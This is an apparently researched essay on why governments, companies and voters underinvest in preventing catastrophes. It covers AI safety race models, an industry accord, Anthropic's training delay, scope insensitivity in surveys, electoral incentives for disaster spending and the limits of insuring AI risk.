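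Taking compute for safety research only from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. Early research helps more because the knowledge reduces danger at every later stage. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. If such a modest loss really reduced the risk this much, present spending on safety would be far too low. But the result depends on an assumption about how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured and which also made the cost-benefit estimates for AI so uncertain.

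### Competition over everyday errors

Competition can also increase some kinds of safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers.

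More safety training reduces accidents, which cost the agencies money through damaged reputations or penalties. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each agency generally invests more in training than would maximise the industry's total profits. Gan's companies also race to take business from their rivals, but they win it by developing AI sooner rather than by making fewer errors.

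The provider may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict minimum lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, fairly small errors that harm the businesses using the AI and become predictably rarer as an AI company collects more training data. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not customers, so this kind of competition would do little to prevent one.

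### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The agreement has no penalties, though it acknowledges that laws may follow. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

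The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects them to race as fast as before. Its audits could still reduce risk by encouraging more safety work. In the model, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Combining the same increase with a common rule on research lowers the chance to 4 percent.

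Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that audits could also help by letting companies verify that their rivals are holding back. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results, and making it law would not change this unless the law also required disclosure.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has since slowed down, although no rule binds its rivals to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment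 and related projects.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The loss is smaller in Gan's model. If a company arrived six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 31 percent, and its expected value by roughly 4 percent. Accepting a loss of that size is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which no company ever slows down alone. It does not refute the models, which describe companies that care only about profit, since a company may have other motives or expect to profit from a reputation for safety.

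Six weeks is also far less than some forecasters think is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go far enough. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such rules using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays were this short because research continued during each wait with the best model already in use, which was only slightly weaker.

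## Surveys and experiments on how people value large losses

The companies in the race models know how much they would lose in a catastrophe and act accordingly, but ordinary people may not value large losses so consistently. If a disaster that kills a billion people seems to them only slightly worse than one that kills a million, they will want about the same protection against both. A government that followed public opinion could then spend far too little on protection against the larger one.

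### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to base a damages claim on contingent valuation, a method that surveys people on what they would pay to prevent a harm. The company hired economists to test the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) checked whether people would pay more to prevent a larger harm.

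In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped adults in two shopping malls in Georgia and gave them a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that drown in open oil ponds. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, and households would pay for the nets through higher prices. Each person received one of three versions at random, with a different number of birds in each.

| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment | Usable answers |
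|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average answer by 10 percent, and the differences among the three sets of answers were not statistically significant. The team had discarded 29 percent of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or answered $0 in protest at the question.

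Insensitivity to numbers could make a society overspend on small harms as well as underspend on large ones. If 100 million households each paid the average sum in these answers, they would spend $4 million per bird in the smallest version and $44,000 per bird in the largest.

### Pricing an image

People asked what they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil probably picture a single exhausted bird covered in it. According to Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, the sum they name expresses their feeling about that image, and the feeling is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. Similarly, Kahneman reported in 1986 that people in Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up polluted lakes throughout Ontario than to clean up those in one region. In an experiment by Baron and Greene, people offered no more for a programme that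 saved ten times as many human lives.

Numbers have some effect on how people value losses when people can easily tell whether the numbers are large or small, or when the same person sees several of them. Even then, people tend to add the size of a loss to how much they care about what is lost, when they should multiply the two. Kahneman and Ritov described declines of different sizes in animal species that ranged from popular to obscure. A steeper decline raised contributions by about the same amount for popular and obscure species. If people valued each animal, it would have raised contributions more for the popular species. People may likewise treat a disaster's death toll as one more bad feature, alongside how painful or unfair the disaster is.

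### Carson's reply

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Carson (1997) replied that poor surveys produce this result and that good ones can generally avoid it. He conceded that the bird study was evidence of insensitivity if one accepted a quick survey in a mall. But the questionnaire had also described the three totals as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. Someone who cared about the population's survival rather than each bird had little reason to pay more for the larger totals.

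A few very large answers also obscured the pattern. When Carson reanalysed the data without the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers, the estimated payment rose from about $48 for the smallest total to about $64 for the largest. Schkade and Payne had repeated the study with about 30 people for each version, who thought aloud in front of an interviewer. Without the six largest answers, the averages for the three versions were $38, $45 and $61.

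Carson also listed more than 30 surveys in which separate groups gave significantly different values to different amounts of a good. The goods included farmland, wetlands, old forests and fewer deaths in car accidents. Only a handful of studies found no clear difference. Carson attributed these results to small samples, unclear descriptions, hurried settings and respondents who doubted that the larger programme would work. In Kentucky, people valued preserving all of the state's horse farms less than preserving 75 percent of them, probably because saving every farm seemed implausible. Respondents to a survey about preventing human extinction could have the same doubt.

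Carson's count is strong evidence against Kahneman's claim that insensitivity is inevitable. But a survey counts as sensitive if payments rise by more than chance would explain, however small the rise.

### How much payments rise

The size of the response is easier to compare across surveys with a simple formula. Let Q be the amount of the good and W the average payment, and suppose that

W = A × Q^ε

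where A is a constant. If ε is 0, payments ignore the amount. If ε is 1, they rise in proportion to it, so that doubling the amount doubles the payment. Two versions of a survey are enough to calculate ε:

ε = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

The table applies the formula to results that Carson and Kahneman and colleagues report.

| What people would pay for | Increase in the amount | Increase in the payment | Increase for each doubling |
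|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 100 times | 10% | 1% |
| Saving birds, Schkade and Payne without the six largest answers | 100 times | 58% | 7% |
| Removing a risk of death from chlorinated water | About 600 times | About 300% | 16% |
| Preventing road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 17% |
| Protecting wilderness | About 10 times the area | 176% | 36% |

Results for the same kind of good can differ widely. In another survey about the same 57 western wilderness areas, people would pay only 28 percent more to protect all of them than to protect one.

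Whether these increases are too small depends on the good. People may reasonably care less about the hundredth wilderness area than the first, and Carson notes that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. But for small risks to a person's own life, removing twice the risk should be worth almost twice as much, and the 16 percent increase for chlorinated water falls far short of that.

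*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* describes how the dispute has since moved from whether payments rise to whether they rise enough. In 1993, a panel that advised the US government on such surveys had already listed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage as a fault that made a survey unreliable (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*). In 2012, Desvousges and two colleagues proposed criteria for an adequate response. They found that nearly all past surveys lacked the data needed to apply those criteria, according to *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016).

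Newer surveys can still pass the basic test of whether people will pay more for a larger reduction in risk. In *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease*, a survey in several countries, more people agreed to pay for the larger of two risk reductions at every price that both groups saw. The main sample of 8,905 excluded people who failed a probability test or rushed through the questions, so the general public might respond less to the size of the risk reduction.

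### Numbing to lives lost

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues use the term "psychophysical numbing" for the tendency to care less about each additional death as the toll rises. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues, people thought a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a Rwandan refugee camp was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

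Fetherstonhaugh and his colleagues also asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to judge the grant partly by the share of the threatened people it would save.

That habit could weaken support for preventing global catastrophes, because any affordable measure may remove only a small share of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, might look ineffective because it would reduce the risk by only about a twentieth.

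Some commentators argue that society should be especially averse to losing many lives at once. Suppose one hazard kills ten people every year, while another has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 1,000. Both cause ten expected deaths a year, but a person with "catastrophe aversion" would pay more to remove the second. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of people's attitudes to such risks and found more evidence against this preference than for it. A lack of catastrophe aversion does not by itself cause underfunding, because someone who values the two hazards equally still counts all the expected deaths from the rarer one. Numbing is more serious because it leads people to value the larger loss at less than its full expected amount.

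### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first two, but he believed the difference between the last two was far greater because only extinction ends the human future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about other people. They asked whether the step from no catastrophe to one that killed 80 percent of humanity was worse than the step from 80 to 100 percent. Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they thought the second step was worse. It covers only people who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, at least 78 percent of each group.

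| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survives | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, the future is long and extraordinarily good | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The infertility version weakened that focus by removing the deaths, although its effect in the American sample could be due to chance. The reminder about the future roughly doubled the share in both countries.

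The unprompted answers are not an example of scope insensitivity, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second, and someone who counts deaths accurately will say that it is worse. Not every such answer is an oversight either, since half of the British respondents kept it even after the reminder, and some of them may believe that people who never exist lose nothing. But the large effect of one short text suggests that many people had not thought about the question before, so their first answers are a poor guide to what they would want after reflection.

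### What people think society should spend

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2022 survey of 185 Americans. The median respondent thought that the world spent 2 percent of its income on reducing the risk of human extinction and should spend 11 percent. Two percent would be roughly $2 trillion a year, so respondents either greatly overestimated current spending or counted very broad efforts, such as clean energy. About 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority.

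Support looked weaker when people had to compare extinction with other problems. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

Disbelief in the risk does not explain this ranking. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to be the highest priority. With about 8 billion people alive, a 30 percent chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. In a Chinese sample, the median estimate was 15 percent and the median threshold was 40 percent.

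Coleman and colleagues then tested two ways of changing respondents' views. Some respondents first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent but did not change how people ranked extinction against other issues. A short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12 to 5 percent but changed neither the threshold nor the ranking.

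These priorities also changed between surveys. Without any intervention, respondents in January 2023 slightly favoured extinction prevention over five current issues on average, while respondents in March slightly favoured the current issues. The questions before the comparison differed, which may explain the change.

None of these people offered their own money, and the questions covered extinction from any cause. The very large sums that economists cite for AI come from models, not surveys. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that a planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

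Polls about AI have generally measured people's opinions rather than what they would pay. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Respondents named extinction among the main reasons not to develop it. Yet when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. These findings are compatible because respondents can endorse a pause without paying for it. People may accept that AI could cause extinction and still be more willing to act on a danger to their children.

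### Small probabilities and dread

People also misjudge how much weight to give a small chance. In a 1992 model of choices between gambles, Amos Tversky and Kahneman replaced the probability p of a loss with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman's formula for how people weight probabilities has a parameter, γ, which they estimated at 0.69 for losses. With that value, a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4 percent, so people act as though the loss were about four times as likely as it is. The formula is unreliable for much smaller probabilities. It implies that people overweight a one-in-a-million risk about seventyfold, but they often treat such a risk as zero.

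Strong feelings can make people nearly ignore probability, a tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "probability neglect". In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. People responded much more to the probability when the possible loss was only money: to avoid losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18 for the same two chances.

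Slovic's research on "dread" found that people are especially afraid of hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. They rate rare events such as nuclear accidents as more dangerous to society than hazards that kill people one at a time, such as the side effects of medicines. This is consistent with Rheinberger and Treich's finding, because a person can fear a nuclear accident more and still decline to pay extra to prevent it when the expected deaths are equal.

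A small risk may therefore attract too much money or too little. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss from each is $10 million a year. Halving either risk would be worth $5 million a year. If people ignore the first hazard, they won't pay even $1 million a year to halve it. If they dread the second and treat it as ten times as likely as it is, they will pay up to $50 million a year.

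This flexibility is also a weakness, because if low spending counts as evidence of neglect and high spending as evidence of dread, the theory can explain any budget after the fact. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure how much people dread each hazard before looking at what governments spend on it. High spending may also have causes other than dread. For example, voters may think the government owes people more protection against a deliberate attack than against a danger they chose to accept.

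### From survey answers to public budgets

Random assignment makes the experiments good evidence about how people form judgments, but not about the right size of a budget. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that willingness-to-pay surveys require more of respondents than they can realistically do. Most people have no price in mind for a flock of ducks, so they have to construct one on the spot.

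The dollar sums people name are not reliable prices, but they may still indicate which issues people care about most. Kahneman and Ritov asked visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public problems. Some visitors named a sum they would pay, while others rated their political support for action. The two methods ranked the problems similarly, with a correlation of 0.84.

People can rank causes differently when they compare them than when they consider each one alone. Kahneman and colleagues asked people how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to protect coral reefs or to address a cancer among the elderly. When people had seen only one of the causes, the reefs received the higher rating. After seeing both, they rated the cancer higher. In another survey, people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first chose a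 sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it among programmes, they gave the coast 29 cents.

Governments divide limited budgets among many programmes, so rankings resemble their decisions more closely than answers about a single hazard do. For extinction, this makes the sixth-place ranking a better guide to those decisions than the figure of 11 percent of world income. But officials can consult experts and spend months on a choice that a survey respondent makes in seconds. Where agencies apply the same value of a statistical life to every expected death, public insensitivity can lower spending only through the politicians who decide which programmes to fund.

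## Elections and public budgets

A politician who judges the risk of a rare disaster correctly may still gain nothing by preventing it. Prevention costs money now, and taxpayers notice. If it works, voters see no disaster, which is probably what they would have seen without it. If the disaster does happen, someone else will probably be in office by then.

If a hazard has a 1 percent chance of striking each year, the chance that it does not strike during a four-year term is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent. A president who ignores it will therefore almost certainly escape blame. Over two terms the chance is still 92 percent. A $10 billion barrier that removed a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion flood for fifty years would avoid $50 billion of expected loss, or about $14 billion after discounting at 7 percent. Only $4 billion of the $50 billion falls within the first four years, so an officeholder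 who looked no further would reject the barrier.

This reasoning applies better to a politician who neglects one hazard than to one who neglects them all. If a government faced twenty independent hazards of this kind, there would be a 55 percent chance of at least one striking during a four-year term. Parties also outlast their leaders, so they should have some interest in later elections.

### Disaster spending and American votes

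The best-known test of whether voters reward prevention comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They collected data on US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election, they recorded the vote for the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and planning for hurricanes. They then estimated

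vote share = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

with damage and spending measured per person on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national conditions such as the state of the economy. The results therefore depend on how spending in a county changed compared with spending elsewhere.

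An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it went to grants for work such as clearing debris.

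Federal spending moved in the direction these incentives would predict.

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures leave out a large programme of grants to fire departments, most of it related to terrorism. Including it would raise the last figure to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall in 2004 to the government's shift towards terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also told them that relief grew partly because critics had attacked the government for failing victims of earlier disasters. Fear of such criticism is also an electoral motive, but a different one from buying votes with relief payments.

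### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the neglected spending. Counties that received 1 percent more preparedness money over two election cycles had 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 1 percent more spending saved $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within a single cycle. Some of the protection lasts longer, and the total saving comes to about $15 for each dollar if the interest rate is 4 percent and the protection wears out by 6 percent a year.

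The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone means the estimate could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It covers only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved. Healy and Malhotra point out that the estimate is an average for the projects the government chose to fund, and that the next project on the list would probably save less.

How much less depends on how fast returns diminish. The 0.105 is the same kind of elasticity as Parson's *a*. If it stayed constant, preparedness spending would have to grow about twelvefold before another dollar saved only a dollar. Nobody knows whether it would stay constant over so large an increase. Still, this is evidence of underfunding in the strict sense, and unlike the estimates for AI, it is based on measured damage. That damage could be measured because storms and floods strike somewhere in the country every year, whereas a hazard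 that has never struck would leave no such record.

The results support an explanation based on short political horizons less than the paper's title suggests. About 45 percent of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters did not reward those either. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief in the final year before an election earned about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting what happened early in the term. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they seem unwilling to pay before a disaster occurs.

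### Whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it

Election results are not always a guide to what voters want the government to do. Voters who favour flood defences cannot reward a president for defences they have not heard of, but they will usually notice a relief cheque.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 percent of respondents brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents to a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, had a similar preference.

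The same respondents judged hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 points with more spending on relief.

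Respondents in this experiment knew exactly what each governor had done, which real voters seldom do. The experiment therefore shows how people would vote if prevention were as visible as relief, and its results are compatible with what Healy and Malhotra found. Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots and found that voters approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022 (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all similar referendums. With so few cases, one more rejection would have lowered the rate to 73 percent. Some of the votes also took place soon after a disaster.

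Voters' doubts about whether prevention works may matter as much as their ignorance of it. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) showed 810 people in flood-prone villages in Malawi pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. Respondents gave more credit for working hard on relief than on a preparedness plan. But when they learned that a plan had limited the damage, they rewarded it about as much as a donation of relief funds. People who saw several successful plans also became more willing to reward effort on preparedness. Corruption did not seem to explain respondents' initial doubts.

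Voters in Brazil did reward real prevention. In *Voters Sometimes Provide the Wrong Incentives*, Cavalcanti (2018) studied droughts and elections there between 1998 and 2012. After a drought, the president's party lost about five percentage points of the vote on average. Federal relief and prevention together made up for this loss, though voters responded more strongly to relief. Mayors' parties lost about seven points and got no comparable benefit. Before presidential elections, the central government favoured towns run by its allies when distributing relief, but Cavalcanti found no such favouritism in prevention.

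Some politicians may even lose votes when people become safer. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a Brazilian organisation built water cisterns for randomly chosen households in drought-prone areas. Recipients asked politicians for fewer favours and were 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. The effect was concentrated among people who were probably trading votes for a local politician's help on a continuing basis. The mayors had not supplied the cisterns, so the experiment did not test whether voters reward prevention. But it suggests why a mayor whose support depends on giving emergency help might be slow to provide something that makes the help unnecessary.

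Two other papers explain neglect without assuming that voters are careless. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians who know more than voters about their own motives. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents even when certain that those incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. Hartmann explains that these voters may read prevention spending as a sign of corruption, since a corrupt politician can profit from it even when it is useless. *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?* (Magontier, 2020) describes a different problem for local governments. Raising buildings or constructing shelters reduces the danger but also reveals that the place is dangerous.

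The experiments make it unlikely that voters simply prefer relief. More plausibly, they approve of prevention but seldom hear about it and doubt that it will work. Under either explanation, a politician who expects no votes for prevention has reason to neglect it, but under the second, publicity and proof of results could change that incentive. FEMA tried something like this in the late 1990s with Project Impact, which gave communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

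### Spending that rises after a disaster and fades

A disaster draws attention to prevention for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64 percent in favour. Most of the money was for the Central Valley, but 67 percent of voters in distant Los Angeles County supported the bonds. Interest faded quickly in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

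Hurricane Betsy had already flooded New Orleans in 1965, which led to a larger federal programme to improve the levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

American pandemic budgets have a similar history. Congress approved about $6 billion for pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, after the 2003 SARS outbreak and while bird flu was spreading in Asia. In December 2014 it approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola. It approved less between emergencies, such as about $3 billion for all federal biosecurity in 2019.

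Covid-19 funding followed the same pattern. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (Sekar and DeBoth, 2026) describes large one-time payments that temporarily increased public health capacity at every level of government. The CDC's regular funding for core public health has been roughly flat since 2023, with slight cuts in 2024 and 2026. The federal government also decided to terminate Covid-era grants and take money back, according to a 2025 report by Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group.

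In July 2026, ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, published an estimate that federal agencies need $66.9 billion for vaccines, drugs and other medical defences from 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, it will cover only half of that. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that ASPR requested $33.2 billion over three years for BARDA, its branch for developing vaccines, treatments and tests. At 2026 levels, BARDA would receive $5.3 billion. The request came during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and soon after a hantavirus outbreak.

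These gaps do not prove underfunding, because the agencies estimated their needs without weighing them against other priorities. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit estimate for pandemic measures is stronger evidence.

Some of the rise and fall in spending may be reasonable. An outbreak can reveal that a danger is greater than people thought, and a stockpile costs less to maintain than to buy. Much emergency money also pays for the response to a current outbreak, which is closer to relief than to prevention. But a few quiet years are almost no evidence that a once-a-century danger has shrunk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the chance of five years without a pandemic would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. A government that cuts its permanent defences after five such years is probably responding to fading attention.

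### Neglect inside government agencies

Unelected officials can also neglect catastrophic risks. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no US regulation whose public cost-benefit assessment tried to calculate the value of limiting pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI. In some circumstances, the Supreme Court has let agencies treat a small and uncertain risk of disaster as zero.

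Agencies usually have to show that a proposed rule's benefits exceed its costs. The costs of a safety rule are often easy to estimate, but its benefit may depend on a probability that experts dispute. An official who cannot defend an estimate of the benefit may therefore leave the problem alone. Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis but have agencies add a written argument when the numbers are very uncertain, so that they don't have to produce "implausibly definite justifications".

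This requirement applies to regulations, so it could help explain why governments place few limits on dangerous technologies. It has less bearing on how much Congress spends on research or vaccines.

A catastrophic risk also has to reach an agency's agenda before anyone analyses it. About a third of federal regulations carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the others update existing rules. A regulation to address a new danger fits neither category. Phillips-Robins proposed that each relevant agency send the White House a yearly plan listing the catastrophic risks in its field, with estimates of their probability and proposals for reducing them. Publishing the plans would put pressure on Congress and make it harder for leaders to leave a problem to their successors.

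When several offices share responsibility for preparedness, each can hope that another will pay, as countries do with a global public good, and voters cannot easily tell whom to credit. Healy and Malhotra had to combine programmes run by FEMA and the departments of Agriculture, Defense, the Interior, Justice and Homeland Security to calculate total federal spending on preparedness. States also contribute, usually by matching federal grants. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters rewarded governors instead of presidents for federal preparedness money and found that they did not. Divided responsibility plausibly lowers spending, but none of these studies measured by how much.

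### Why defence and basic research get money

Governments spend heavily on aircraft carriers that serve for fifty years and on physics research with no expected use. Short political horizons therefore do not always prevent long-term spending, and a four-year term cannot fully explain why a prevention budget is small.

Unlike most disaster prevention, defence and research spending benefits specific people immediately. A new warship provides wages and contracts years before any war, and a research grant pays a university's staff this year. The recipients know who they are and can lobby for more. Smallpox eradication, by contrast, had no strong lobby. Defence also has a permanent department with a large yearly budget, so its supporters usually argue about changes to an existing sum, while people seeking money to prevent a new kind of disaster have to win a first appropriation.

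Visibility also matters. A rival country's army is visible in peacetime, and a laboratory can announce discoveries long before they are useful. Healy and Malhotra make a similar point about airport security, which grew quickly after the September 2001 attacks. Passengers see it every time they fly and may have rewarded politicians for overspending on it.

Spending with immediate local benefits does not always win votes. Flood-control works employ local builders, yet preparedness spending won no measurable votes. Organised groups that receive public money may therefore influence budgets mainly by lobbying legislators. A large budget also does not show that a government has overcome its short-term focus, since defence or research could receive a great deal of money and still be underfunded.

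If this account is right, the form prevention takes should affect its funding. Vaccine factories and research centres create jobs and people who will defend them. A limit on dangerous experiments, or a rule that delays a profitable product, costs the government little but gives hardly anyone an income. The companies and scientists it restricts also have a strong reason to oppose it from the start.

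## Insurance and liability

Pressure to prevent disasters can come from insurance and liability as well as from government. An insurer has a reason to prevent a disaster it would have to pay for, and so does a company that expects victims to sue. These two pressures drive much of the effort to prevent ordinary accidents, such as factory fires. Both weaken as the possible loss grows, because at some point it exceeds what any insurer or company could pay.

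### What makes a risk insurable

House fires are easy to insure because past fires show roughly how many to expect, most fires destroy only one house, and no single fire can ruin a large insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that insurers also want losses to be accidental, with a clear time, place and cause, and premiums to be low enough that customers will pay them.

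An AI catastrophe fails most of these tests. Insurers have no record of past losses from which to estimate the odds. Losses might also not be independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one fault could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The size of the possible losses is the hardest limit. Trout found no company whose combined policies covered more than about $20 billion, and all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that.

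When insurers cover a hazard, their premiums put a yearly price on the risk before any accident happens. In 1981, researchers inferred from the premiums for American nuclear plants that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years of operation. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents showed the insurers' estimate was closer. Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis also infers a probability from an amount of money, but insurers set these premiums and would lose money if they misjudged the odds.

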